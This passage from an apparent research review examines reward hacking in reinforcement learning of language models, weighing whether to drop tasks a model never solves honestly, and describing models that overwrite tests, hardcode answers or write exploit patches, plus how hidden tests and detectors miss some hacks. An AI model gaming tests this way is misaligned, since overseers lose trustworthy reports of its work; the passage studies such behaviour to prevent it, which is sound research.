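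The data don't fully support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is rare enough to be safe because rarity only delays it. All the starting frequencies in the experiment are multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story in a sample of 640. Training can also reinforce a hack only if it occurs. A 100-step run with 128 responses per step produces 12,800 responses, so a hack with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have about a 12% chance of appearing at least once. Each run therefore has a practical limit below which a hack is unlikely to matter. That limit falls as developers train for longer, and a run with a million responses would produce that hack about ten times.

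The forest story also has no rules that a text could follow better or worse, so nothing competes with the hidden word. This may explain why the results differ from the LeetCode runs on the easy set, in four of which the model still hadn't turned to hacking after 800 steps. When a model can earn the reward honestly, hacking may level off as failures disappear, which can't happen on a task it never solves. The claim that a rare hack is only a matter of time therefore fits unsolved tasks better than solvable ones, which is another reason to suspect that unsolved tasks contribute to hacking.

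The starting hack rate doesn't reliably predict when hacking will dominate if other things change too. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could still take longer to reach that point. Their result doesn't contradict the word experiment, which kept the model and prompt fixed and varied only the hidden word. But it means a developer can't decide whether unsolved tasks are safe to keep just by counting hacks before training.

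### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a model trained on a full set of tasks with one trained on the same set without the tasks the model never solves. No other published study appears to make this comparison either, although AI developers may have made it internally. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research organization EleutherAI considers whether removing easy hacking opportunities while leaving difficult ones would suppress reward hacking. Difficulty there refers to how hard it is for a model to find the loophole, not whether it can solve the task. EleutherAI also reports that its first attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed.

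A direct test would need more than two training sets. Removing 288 problems from a set of 992 without replacing them changes how often the model practices the others. Over 400 steps with 16 problems each, it would see each remaining problem about nine times instead of six or seven. More practice could raise the honest pass rate and reduce hacking for that reason alone. A version of the LeetCode experiment that separates the possible causes would have four conditions:

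- the full hard set
- the hard set without the problems the model never solves
- the hard set without an equal number of problems chosen at random from those it sometimes solves
- the hard set with always-solved problems in place of that same random selection

If unsolved problems are the main source of hacking, removing them should delay it, while removing solvable problems should delay it little or even make it start sooner. If honest successes matter more, the fourth condition should delay hacking even though every unsolved problem remains. All four conditions would need a measure of hacking that doesn't depend on the training set's difficulty, such as the share of responses that overwrite the tests on a common set of test problems.

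Such a test, with ten seeds for each of the four conditions, would take only 320 to 480 GPU hours, compared with about 9,000 (on an older type of processor) for the *SimHack* collection. This estimate is based on the difficulty experiment, where each run took 8 to 12 hours on a single H200, a high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over several. It is less certain whether the result would hold for stronger models. The LeetCode studies used models with at most 4 billion parameters that wrote their code without reasoning first, and the word experiments used one with about a billion. A larger model might overwrite the tests on its first attempt at any problem, in which case removing the unsolved problems might do little to delay hacking.

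## Can a filter tell which tasks are never solved honestly?

A filter meant to drop tasks a model never solves honestly can wrongly drop a task because the model happened to fail the few attempts sampled, or wrongly keep one because a hack passed the tests. Sampling more attempts makes wrongful drops rarer, but it also gives hacks more chances to pass.

### How many failures make a zero?

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that k independent rollouts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The table shows this chance for a task the model solves 2% of the time. The last column gives the highest pass rate consistent with k failures in a row at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k for large k.

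| Rollouts, all failed | Chance of this if p is 2% | Highest p still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 45% |
| 16 | 72% | 17% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 512 | 0.003% | 0.6% |

Published filters are usually near the top of this table. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a guide to one model's training, estimates pass rates from five rollouts. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses three to 12 rollouts per GitHub issue to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. With three rollouts, an issue that the model solves half the time has a one in eight chance of looking impossible.

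*Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Mistral AI, uses 16 attempts per problem. Its developers first dropped the problems that an existing model never solved and trained a new model on the rest. They then used the new model to grade the whole original collection again, so a problem the first model had failed by bad luck could return.

The share of a filter's zeros that are false depends on the pool as well as the number of rollouts. In a pool of 100 tasks the model can't solve and 100 it solves 2% of the time, about 172 tasks would show no success after 16 rollouts each, and 42% of those zeros would be false. After 128 rollouts each, about 108 tasks would show no success, and 7% of those zeros would be false.

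Deeper checks take less compute than they seem to, because the filter only checks whether a task has ever been solved. Sampling can therefore stop at the first success, as *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) points out. A task that the model solves 20% of the time then takes five rollouts on average. If 750 of 1,000 tasks are like that and the model never solves the other 250, a limit of 128 rollouts per task takes about 36,000 rollouts instead of 128,000. About 32,000 of them go to the 250 unsolved tasks.

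No number of failures proves that a model's chance of solving a task honestly is exactly zero, but filtering rarely requires that proof. If a model solves a task honestly once in 10,000 tries on average, and a training run attempts it 160 times, the chance of even one honest success during the run is 1.6%. Treating that task as unsolvable loses almost nothing, unless training on other tasks makes the model better at it.

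### Repeating the labels

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested how reliable such labels are. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using five random seeds. They also drew 128 answers per problem from one fixed version of the model. For 292 of the problems, at most 10% of the answers were correct.

They wanted to re-examine a claim by Chen, He and Zhao that some hard prompts barely improve under training even though the model occasionally solves them. To select such prompts, Chen, He and Zhao had excluded every prompt that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. This rule excluded 218 of the 292 hard problems, but the fixed model solved more than half of those 218 (116) at least once in its 128 attempts.

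The paper's counts also imply that whether a problem earns any reward depends heavily on the training run. A single run left about 144 of the 292 problems without any reward, but only 64 earned nothing in all five runs. A developer who dropped the 144 after one run would have lost about 80 problems that earned a reward in another run on the same data. Nine problems earned some reward in every training run but were never solved in the 128 later attempts. Sampling luck might explain those nine, or training might have made them solvable for a while.

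If a task is dropped after scoring zero in any one run, each additional run wrongly removes more solvable tasks. A task that the model solves 10% of the time fails all 16 rollouts in a run about 19% of the time. If a developer screens it five times and drops it for good at the first zero, the chance of losing it rises to 64%. The same thing happens in staged training when each new screen covers only the tasks that survived the last one. Pooling the rollouts from all the runs into one estimate avoids this.

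Chakma and colleagues then estimated how closely two lists of hard problems would agree if both were made by testing the same unchanged model. They called a problem hard if its observed pass rate was at most 10%, and measured agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The expected agreement was 0.63 with eight rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 rollouts, and reaching 0.90 was projected to take 242. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to the 128-rollout data. When the researchers tested it on fresh samples of 40 and 64 rollouts, the actual agreement was about 0.03 higher than predicted.

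That analysis uses a threshold of 10% rather than zero, but with eight rollouts the two rules are identical, because a single success is 12.5%. The figure of 0.63 therefore applies directly to a filter that drops problems with no success in eight attempts. If the two lists are equally long, about 77% of the problems on one would also be on the other. The figures for more rollouts don't apply directly, because the 10% rule then allows up to one success in 16 rollouts, four in 40 and 24 in 242. All these figures depend on the model and the dataset, and labels would be steadier in a pool with few problems near the threshold.

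Some false zeros remain no matter how many answers are sampled. Chakma and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and under that limit their grading program could not read 79% of the answers from the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two thirds of the problems looked hard as a result, and the researchers left this model out of their evidence. For the smaller model, making the limit five times as long changed the list of hard problems no more than repeating the evaluation did. A test that rejects correct solutions has the same effect as a limit that is too short, because the model fails however often it tries.

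### When a hack counts as a pass

Most filters take their pass rate from the training reward, which measures p + h. That makes four cases possible:

| Honest and hack rate | Dynamic sampling | Removing tasks with no reward | Removing tasks with no honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, h = 0 | Discards every group | Removes the task | Removes the task |
| p = 0, h > 0 | Keeps groups that mix hacks and failures | Keeps the task if a hack turns up in the sample | Removes the task |
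| p > 0, h = 0 | Keeps groups that mix solutions and failures | Keeps the task, barring a false zero | Keeps the task, barring a false zero |
| p > 0, h > 0 | Keeps mixed groups, hacks included | Usually keeps the task | Keeps the task and its loophole, barring a false zero |

The proposal targets the tasks in the second row, but a filter based on the training reward removes them reliably only when hacks are rare. Suppose the model hacks once in 1,000 attempts. With 16 rollouts per task, about 98% of the tasks it can't solve will show no reward and be removed. With 128 rollouts, a hack turns up on 12% of those tasks, and with 512, on 40%. A developer who samples more to avoid false zeros therefore lets more hacked tasks through, unless the filter measures success by something other than the training reward.

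Once training has made the hack common, the filter favors the unsolvable tasks it is supposed to remove. For example, a curriculum might pick tasks in proportion to their measured pass rate times their failure rate, which favors tasks with about 50% success. An unsolvable task that the model hacks 50% of the time gets a weight of 0.25, while a task that it solves honestly 90% of the time gets 0.09. The curriculum would choose the unsolvable task almost three times as often, and every success on it would be a hack. Periodic re-screening can also return an unsolvable task to the training set as soon as the model learns to cheat on it.

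Some widely used collections contain tasks like this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and let the agents read and edit the test files. Nine problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones, so an agent could hardly pass without hardcoding the answer or changing the tests. The three commercial agents in the study hardcoded answers on two, three and four of the nine problems. On the other 145, none did so more than 2.1% of the time. The difference is large, though nine problems are too few to give a precise rate.

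### Checking a pass with hidden tests

To measure p, a developer has to check the passing rollouts with a method the model can't exploit. Rollouts that earned no reward don't need this check, so the work is manageable when few attempts pass.

The simplest check is a second set of tests hidden from the model. Deng and colleagues could label every rollout in their coding runs because the real tests remained available even when a model replaced them with its own. They counted a response as correct only if it passed all the real tests and if any test function it included rejected a trivial answer and accepted a reference solution.

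In Deng and colleagues' other loophole, the prompt shows the tests that determine the reward. They labeled a response as a hack only if it passed these visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Code that passed the visible tests and only some of the hidden ones went into a third category, even though it earned the full reward. A filter should therefore count confirmed solutions rather than every pass not labeled a hack, because some of those passes are wrong answers.

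Hidden tests catch blatant cheating well. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on synthetic programming problems, examined 700 rollouts and found 60 that hardcoded sample answers or returned a guess. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the remaining one also contained a correct algorithm. Gabor and colleagues hid up to 30% of each problem's tests and had similar success on the problems with sound tests, but three wrong solutions from Claude Code still passed every test. These solutions used shortcuts that happened to work on the kind of inputs in the test suite, so hiding part of that suite couldn't expose them.

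Hidden tests can also be wrong. In *X-Coder*'s own training data, 5.27% of the individual test labels were incorrect. If these errors were independent, a correct program would pass every test in a 20-test suite only about a third of the time. *X-Coder* reduces the effect of wrong labels by rewarding the share of tests passed. But if a filter requires a perfect score, a single wrong label would make it record zero honest success on a task that the model solves every time.

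### Checking a pass against a reference solution

A known correct solution allows a stricter check. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used one to find out how often the tests of real software tasks accept wrong patches. The audit of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues, went as follows:

1. A language model receives the issue, the tests and the start of the reference fix, and writes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue.
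2. A program runs the most promising patches against the tests.
3. It compares the text of each passing patch with the reference fix and discards copies.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on six to 12 inputs. The script runs on the reference fix and on each patch, and a patch counts as an exploit if any result differs.

When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, an exploit passed the tests on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). One such patch returned the same text for every input of a certain type. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. It fell to 32% when the attacker couldn't see the reference fix, which is closer to the conditions of training. These rates measure how often a determined attacker can get past the tests, so they are not estimates of h.

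The comparison in steps 3 and 4 is the useful part for a filter, and a developer could run it on a model's own passing patches. It exposes hacks and also keeps honest solutions from being mistaken for them. When the attacker couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be that fix, because the shortest way to pass the tests was to solve the issue.

The weakness of the method is that a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be right. Rajan applied the same script-based check to 873 patches from the data used to train an open coding agent. All of them had passed their tests, and none was a copy of the reference fix. The share that counts as wrong depends on how strict the check is:

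| Criterion | Share of the 873 patches |
|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the issue describes | 19.4% |
| A model reviewer also judges the patch wrong | 6.9% |

A filter that used the first criterion would reject many valid solutions and so wrongly count some solved tasks as never solved. The last criterion is more plausible but relies on models' judgments, and no person labeled any of these cases. When a second model reviewed the same patches, at least one of the two models called 10.5% of them wrong, but both did so for only 6.4%. The check is cheap, at about five cents per patch.

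Many tasks have no spare tests to hide, so a developer might ask a language model to write some. In Rajan's results, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. In a separate run, one faulty test asserted that a function decodes text when it is documented to encode it. Every correct solution would fail such a test, so using it in the filter would make a solvable task look impossible. Running each new test on the reference solution first catches this mistake.

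Checking a new test against the reference fix doesn't show whether the test catches wrong patches. Rajan also had a model judge whether each new test would reject a particular wrong patch. Among tests that had gone through the reference-fix check, the model said "yes" in 42 cases that could be verified, and in 16 of them it was wrong because the patch passed the test. The sample covers only a handful of tasks, but running the test on the wrong patch answers the question directly, so there is little reason to rely on the judge.

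### Checking a pass with a detector

Without a hidden test or a reference solution, a developer can have a language model read the rollout and look for hacks. On the problems with sound tests in *EvilGenie*, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the known hacks. But the whole comparison contained only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers only spot-checked the solutions that no automatic check had flagged.

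Larger comparisons show more errors. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines several collections of hacks, the two best general-purpose models were more than 93% accurate, but the detectors did clearly worse on two of the six open-ended collections. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined why models miss hacks. The models often excused a stub or other degenerate solution as poor engineering, and they tended to accept a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted it.

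Missed hacks do much more damage to this filter than false alarms. Suppose a model never solves a task honestly but hacks it half the time, so that 128 rollouts produce about 64 hacked passes. If the detector misses 5% of hacks at random, there is a 96% chance that it misses at least one, and a filter that keeps any task solved at least once will then wrongly keep this one. If the detector instead wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions, the effect is small. For a task with an honest pass rate of 2%, the chance of recording no honest passes in 128 rollouts, and so wrongly dropping the task, rises only from 7.5% to 8.6%. A developer should therefore set the detector to flag anything doubtful, and check more carefully when only one or two passes keep a task in the training set. Real misses aren't random, though. A detector that doesn't recognize a trick may miss it every time, and running the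 same detector again won't help.

### Why not correct the reward instead?

A detector accurate enough for this filter could also be used to correct the reward. If every detected hack earns zero, all rollouts on an unsolvable task earn zero, so GRPO gets no signal from them. The task can then stay in the training set without teaching the model to cheat. This also removes the reward for hacks on solvable tasks, which dropping tasks cannot do.

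It matters how training handles detected hacks. Wong and colleagues removed hacked rollouts from the update instead of giving them a low reward. They used perfect labels, so no successful hack contributed to training, yet hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. The model was never penalized for hacking, and it still earned reward for correct answers that also overwrote the tests. Those answers came from problems the model could solve, so dropping the unsolved problems would not have removed that reward, and even a perfect filter might not have prevented these outbreaks.

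The filter has one advantage over correcting the reward. When a detector decides the reward, training favors any hack the detector misses, and Deng and colleagues warn that models may learn to disguise their hacking. A filter that runs once, before training, puts no such pressure on the model. The detector also doesn't need to be as accurate if the model rarely hacks at that point, because few of the passes it judges will be hacks. Repeated screening during training loses much of this advantage, because the unsolvable tasks that remain will be the ones whose hacks the detector can't recognize.

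## Does a model lose anything when tasks it has never solved are removed?

A model trained with plain GRPO loses almost nothing in the short run when developers remove the tasks it has never solved, because it wasn't learning from them. Over a longer run it can lose something, because a task it fails today may become solvable after it has practiced others. Some training methods also let a model learn directly from its failures, and removing these tasks takes away that chance.

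### Training without the unsolved problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH dataset. On 190 problems, all 512 answers had the same outcome. When the model was trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished, as the GRPO formula predicts, and the updates came mainly from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The 190 include both problems the model always solved and problems it never solved, but GRPO treats them alike.

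It is harder to predict what happens to a whole training run when the unsolved problems are missing. The same researchers gave each model eight attempts at every problem and then trained it on different parts of the dataset. The scores below are averages over five math benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Trained on all problems | Trained on problems solved at least once in eight | Trained on problems never solved in eight |
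|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

(By one of the paper's two definitions, the "solved at least once" set also leaves out the problems that the model solved all eight times. A separate comparison that kept those problems also favored removal for both Qwen models.)

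The gains over the full dataset are too small to show that removal helps. AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.67 points. Each Qwen model got one more AIME problem right, which accounts for all of the smaller model's gain and most of the larger model's. A safer reading is that removing the unsolved problems did no measurable harm.

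The comparison can't show a delayed loss, though. The checkpoints of the full run end at step 58, and each step covered 128 problems, or about one pass through the 7,500 training problems in total. The model therefore saw each unsolved problem about once and couldn't return to it after learning from the others. All the runs also had the same rollout budget, so removing some problems gave the model more practice on the rest.

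### A correlation of minus 0.86

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that problems on which all of a model's rollouts fail hold back its performance. They cite as support a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of such problems.

To get this figure, they trained with two versions of GRPO, one stronger than the other, and compared the two models' test scores at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they divided both scores by the higher one, so the better model always scored 1. Then they correlated these relative scores with the share of problems where every attempt failed.

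A weaker model fails more problems, so the correlation between low scores and all-failed problems would appear even if those problems had no effect on learning. Suppose one version learns faster just because its learning rate suits the model better. At every checkpoint, it will have a relative score of 1 and fewer all-failed problems than the other version, whose score will be lower. The reported significance (p < 0.001) doesn't rule out this explanation, and it is probably overstated because successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other.

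Isolating the effect of the unsolved problems requires changing only the training set. The comparison on MATH comes close to that, and its gains were about a point at most.

Zhang, Han and colleagues have better evidence that unsolved problems waste compute. In their runs, the model failed every attempt at more than 35% of the problems. To fill a batch with other problems, a developer then has to sample about 1.5 times as many problems as the batch holds (1 ÷ 0.65). Their method, which changes how many rollouts each problem gets and which rollouts enter the update, cut total training compute by about 48% and matched or improved GRPO's test results.

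### Learning from a group of failures

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose a method called RL-ZVP that also learns from unanimous groups. It leaves groups with mixed results to GRPO. When all the rollouts pass, it rewards every token (a word or piece of a word), and when all fail, it penalizes them:

advantage of a token in an all-failed group = −α × (highest entropy in the response − entropy of this token)

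Entropy measures how unsure the model was when it chose the token. It is close to 0 if one choice was almost certain and higher if many were plausible. The constant α sets the overall strength of the penalty and is usually 0.1. If the most uncertain token in a failed answer has an entropy of 2, a token with an entropy of 0.1 gets an advantage of −0.19, one with 1.5 gets −0.05, and the most uncertain token gets 0. Le and colleagues penalize uncertain tokens less because these often begin a new line of reasoning, which the model might need on a later attempt.

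With this method, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 8.61 points higher on OlympiadBench than with GRPO (58.20 against 49.59), and 5.15 points higher on average over six math benchmarks. But these gains come from all-solved and all-failed groups together. For a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, Le and colleagues also tested the two separately, on three benchmarks:

| Unanimous groups that RL-ZVP learns from | Average accuracy |
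|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 46.79 |
| All-failed groups only | 47.25 |
| All-solved groups only | 47.75 |
| Both | 49.90 |
| Both, with the same reward or penalty for every token | 46.88 |

On their own, the all-failed groups added 0.46 points. On top of the all-solved groups, they added 2.15.

Even the larger figure is uncertain. Nearly two thirds of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. The gain also depends on the strength of the penalty, α. It disappeared when α was 0.05, and when α was 0.30 the model did worse than under GRPO. Le and colleagues compared these settings on the same three benchmarks, which favors the full method at its best setting.

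Failures may matter more for the 8B model. At the start of training, it solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch, so nearly all its groups were all-failed. GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply during the first 200 updates, while RL-ZVP's rose smoothly. Le and colleagues attribute this to the failed groups. That is plausible, since there must have been few all-solved groups that early, but they didn't run the separate test at this size.

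Other researchers' results don't settle this question. In *Beyond Entropy* (2026), a rival method called CPO, which judges tokens by something other than entropy, beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average when both trained only on unanimous groups. Entropy is therefore probably a rough guide to which tokens caused a failure, but the comparison again mixes all-solved with all-failed groups. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training a 0.8B model with RL-ZVP added to its own version of GRPO raised the model's score on language tasks from 25.2 to 29.0, but that rise includes whatever GRPO would have achieved alone.

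### Penalties when only a hack can pass

If a model can't solve a task, it can escape such a penalty only by hacking. Le and colleagues tested only mathematics and didn't look for hacking, so the size of the danger has to be calculated.

An equal penalty on every failure does surprisingly little. Probabilities add up to one, so lowering all responses by the same proportion changes nothing. What remains on average is a small push toward any response that avoids the penalty, and its size is roughly:

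rollouts per group × penalty × hack rate

With 16 rollouts, a penalty of 0.1 and one hack in 1,000 attempts, that comes to 0.0016 per visit. GRPO already gives lone hacks an average reward of 0.06 per visit at the same hack rate, so the penalty adds less than 3% to that. The same reasoning may explain why RL-ZVP gained almost nothing over GRPO when every token in a group got the same reward or penalty.

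Unequal penalties could be riskier. LENS, another method tested in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. This moves the model from its most common mistakes toward responses it rarely tries, which may include hacks. Suppose the most common mistakes make up 90% of attempts and hacks 0.1%. If penalties halve the share of those mistakes and everything else grows in proportion, the hack rate rises to 0.55%. The chance that a group of 16 contains a hack then rises from 1.6% to 8.4%, and GRPO reinforces the hacks that appear. RL-ZVP is also meant to encourage alternatives, but in Le and colleagues' runs the model became more certain of its choices overall, so this shift may not happen with every method.

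Penalizing failure also discourages the best response to an impossible task, which is to report that it can't be done. If the whole group fails, GRPO makes that response no more or less likely, whereas a penalty makes it less likely, along with the careless attempts.

Penalizing failures heavily can also damage the model without teaching it anything. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh tried a method that puts very large weights on failures when the model nearly always fails. On their path-finding puzzle, the model's answers degenerated into repeated characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

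### Easier tasks that unlock harder ones

The same puzzle is the clearest example of delayed value. The model gets a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from a center, and must write the path from the center to the end of one branch. All four training methods failed on the hard version, in which the star has ten branches of ten nodes each.

Prakash and Buvanesh then made half the training set an easier version of the puzzle, with five branches of five nodes, and left the algorithm unchanged. The model learned the easier version and then the hard one. They think the easier puzzles taught it skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back to try another, that made it much more likely to find a complete solution to the hard puzzle.

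Some easier versions didn't work. When the added puzzles had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then gave an answer, which fails on a star with ten branches. When the branches had only two nodes, the model could read the answer off the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward leveled off at about 0.5, because the model solved all the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones. A mixture of all four versions worked, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which easier tasks are useful.

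The hard puzzles stayed in the training set throughout these experiments, but Prakash and Buvanesh also mention two models, trained for another purpose, that come close to a removal experiment. One trained only on five-by-five puzzles and solved about 65% of the hard ones. The other trained on an equal mix of five-by-five and hard puzzles and solved about 85%. So most of the ability came from the easier puzzles, and including the hard ones added about 20 percentage points. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the paper reports one model of each kind, but it gives an idea of what a developer might lose by screening the tasks once and removing every hard puzzle.

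Similar changes happen outside this puzzle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on easy tasks before hard ones let models solve problems they had failed in up to 256 attempts. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* reports that queries for search agents switch between giving a training signal and giving none as the model changes. In a more extreme case, a screen before training would have removed nearly all the problems for Le and colleagues' 8B model, although the share with unanimous results fell during training.

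### A sudden jump from near zero

A model can also spend hundreds of training steps solving almost none of a set of tasks and then learn all of them at once. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built DELTA, a collection of synthetic coding problems, to study this in *RL Grokking Recipe*. One part is based on a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They turned the game into a new, small programming language so that no model could have seen solutions during earlier training. In one family of 742 training problems, the program has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each.

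Plain GRPO made no progress, as expected. Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, and the share of fully correct programs was still below 0.01%.
2. They switched to a reward for passing every test. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems, then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

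A filter could easily have removed these tasks before the jump. Each step covered 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the model visited each problem about 29 times during those 450 steps. Even at a 1% success rate, the highest possible in that period, the model would have failed all 16 rollouts in each of the first three visits on about 62% of the problems. A developer who dropped tasks after three such visits would have lost most of the family.

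The result is a limited guide to ordinary training sets. All 742 problems share one strategy, so finding it on one problem helps with the rest, whereas the issues in a typical GitHub collection have much less in common. Sun and colleagues also knew that every problem was solvable. The model's learning depended on the partial credit given in the first stage, so under plain GRPO a developer would have lost nothing by removing the whole family.

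The long wait also gives a model time to find hacks. The 450 steps contain about 346,000 rollouts. If the tests had a loophole that the model hit once in 1,000 attempts, it would have received the full reward for hacking about 346 times before it learned to solve the problems, even if training never made the hack more frequent. Honest solutions would have produced little reward to compete with the hack, because they succeeded less than 1% of the time. The tasks that take longest to become useful can therefore also be the ones where hacking has the most opportunity to take over first.

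Learning to solve a problem it used to fail can also make a model worse at other problems. In the experiments on MATH, the researchers took ten problems that the model had failed eight times and trained a separate copy of it on each. Three copies never earned any reward. Four others went from a success rate of 0.00 on their problem to 0.98 or higher. Two of those four improved on both AMC and MATH-500, and the other two got worse on both. On one geometry problem that lowered scores, the model learned to give the correct answer without any working. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65% to 48%.

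### Removing a task for good or for a while

Permanently removing a task because the current model fails it assumes that every later version will fail it too. If developers had screened the path-finding puzzles before training, they would have permanently removed all the ten-by-ten ones. If they had screened those puzzles again after training the model on the five-by-five ones, they would have found a success rate of about 65% and put them back. The ten-by-ten puzzles could then have provided a useful training signal immediately.

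A developer who retests removed tasks gives up little learning and saves compute. For example, extending the LeetCode run from the difficulty experiment to 4,000 steps, at 256 rollouts per step, would take about a million rollouts. An estimated 288 of the 992 problems are unsolved, and if they stayed in and remained unsolved, they would use about 297,000 of those rollouts. Removing them and testing each with 16 rollouts every 400 steps would use about 46,000, which saves about a quarter of the run's rollouts. However, a problem that becomes solvable just after one test would stay out of training for up to 400 steps, until the next test. It may stay out longer if the model solves it so rarely that all 16 rollouts fail.

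Dynamic sampling doesn't save these rollouts, because it discards groups only after generating them. When Le and colleagues used the same number of rollouts for both methods, their 8B model averaged 35.1 with dynamic sampling and 49.9 with GRPO. Dynamic sampling needed three to five times as many rollouts to reach 49.6.

Retesting removed tasks helps only if the remaining tasks teach the model what it needs to solve them. A model that trains only on two-branch puzzles may never pass a later test on ten-branch ones, so a removal meant to be temporary could become permanent. In the DELTA experiment, the model began learning from partial credit on the unsolved problems, which removing them would have prevented.

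How much a model loses when a task is permanently removed depends on why it failed the task. If the test rejects correct fixes, as many did in the SWE-Gym audit, even a better model's correct fix would fail, so removing the task takes away no chance to learn from correct fixes until someone repairs the test.

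## Do the hardest solvable tasks teach the most?

A filter that drops every task with no success in eight rollouts also drops 43% of the tasks that the model solves 10% of the time. A developer may also raise the threshold, because hacks on rarely solved tasks are almost as risky as hacks on unsolvable ones. If the filter requires two successes in eight, it drops 81% of the tasks with a 10% pass rate.

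The hardest solvable tasks seem to teach a model the most when it already solves most of its training set, because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, and attempts at easy tasks rarely differ in reward. Small models trained on difficult material have lost almost nothing when these tasks were dropped. The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics, and none of the experiments measured test gaming.

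### The theory behind medium difficulty

If a model solves a task with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance to argue for tasks of medium difficulty. They compare the current model with the best model that training could reach while a penalty of strength β limits how far it drifts. The distance between the two, they claim, is at least:

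p(1 − p) ÷ (2β²)

This minimum is highest at 50%, so they conclude that such tasks carry the strongest learning signal.

The claimed minimum is wrong, though, because at a pass rate of 50% it exceeds the exact distance for every β. The paper's own formula for the exact distance is ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, which gives 4.3 when β = 0.1 and p = 50%, while the supposed minimum is 12.5. The exact distance also peaks at a lower pass rate when the penalty is weaker. With β = 0.1 it peaks near 10%, and even a task with a pass rate of 1% has a larger exact distance (5.3) than one at 50%.

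The variance is still a good approximation when the penalty is so strong that the model can barely change, so it describes how much the model can learn from a task in the next small step. Over a whole run, the model can learn more from a rarely solved task because it has more room to improve.

The chance that a group of G rollouts is mixed, so that GRPO can learn from it, is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

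| Pass rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 16 rollouts, a task with a 20% pass rate produces a mixed group 97% of the time, almost as often as a task with a 50% pass rate. GRPO also gives every mixed group the same total of squared advantages. Having a pass rate of exactly 50% therefore matters less than the variance suggests, but a pass rate of 1% or 2% is still a serious disadvantage.

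Both formulas describe a single visit to a task. A task that starts at a 50% solve rate may soon reach 100% and stop contributing, while one that starts at 5% may reach the medium range later. Only training runs can show which effect matters more.

### The hardest tenth of a grade-school dataset

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which examples a developer should choose with a budget for only a tenth of a dataset. They mainly used GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school word problems. Before training, each model answered every problem five times. The researchers then trained it on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from the middle or a random tenth. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight rollouts per step. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the test problems:

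| Model | Hardest | Random | Middle | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
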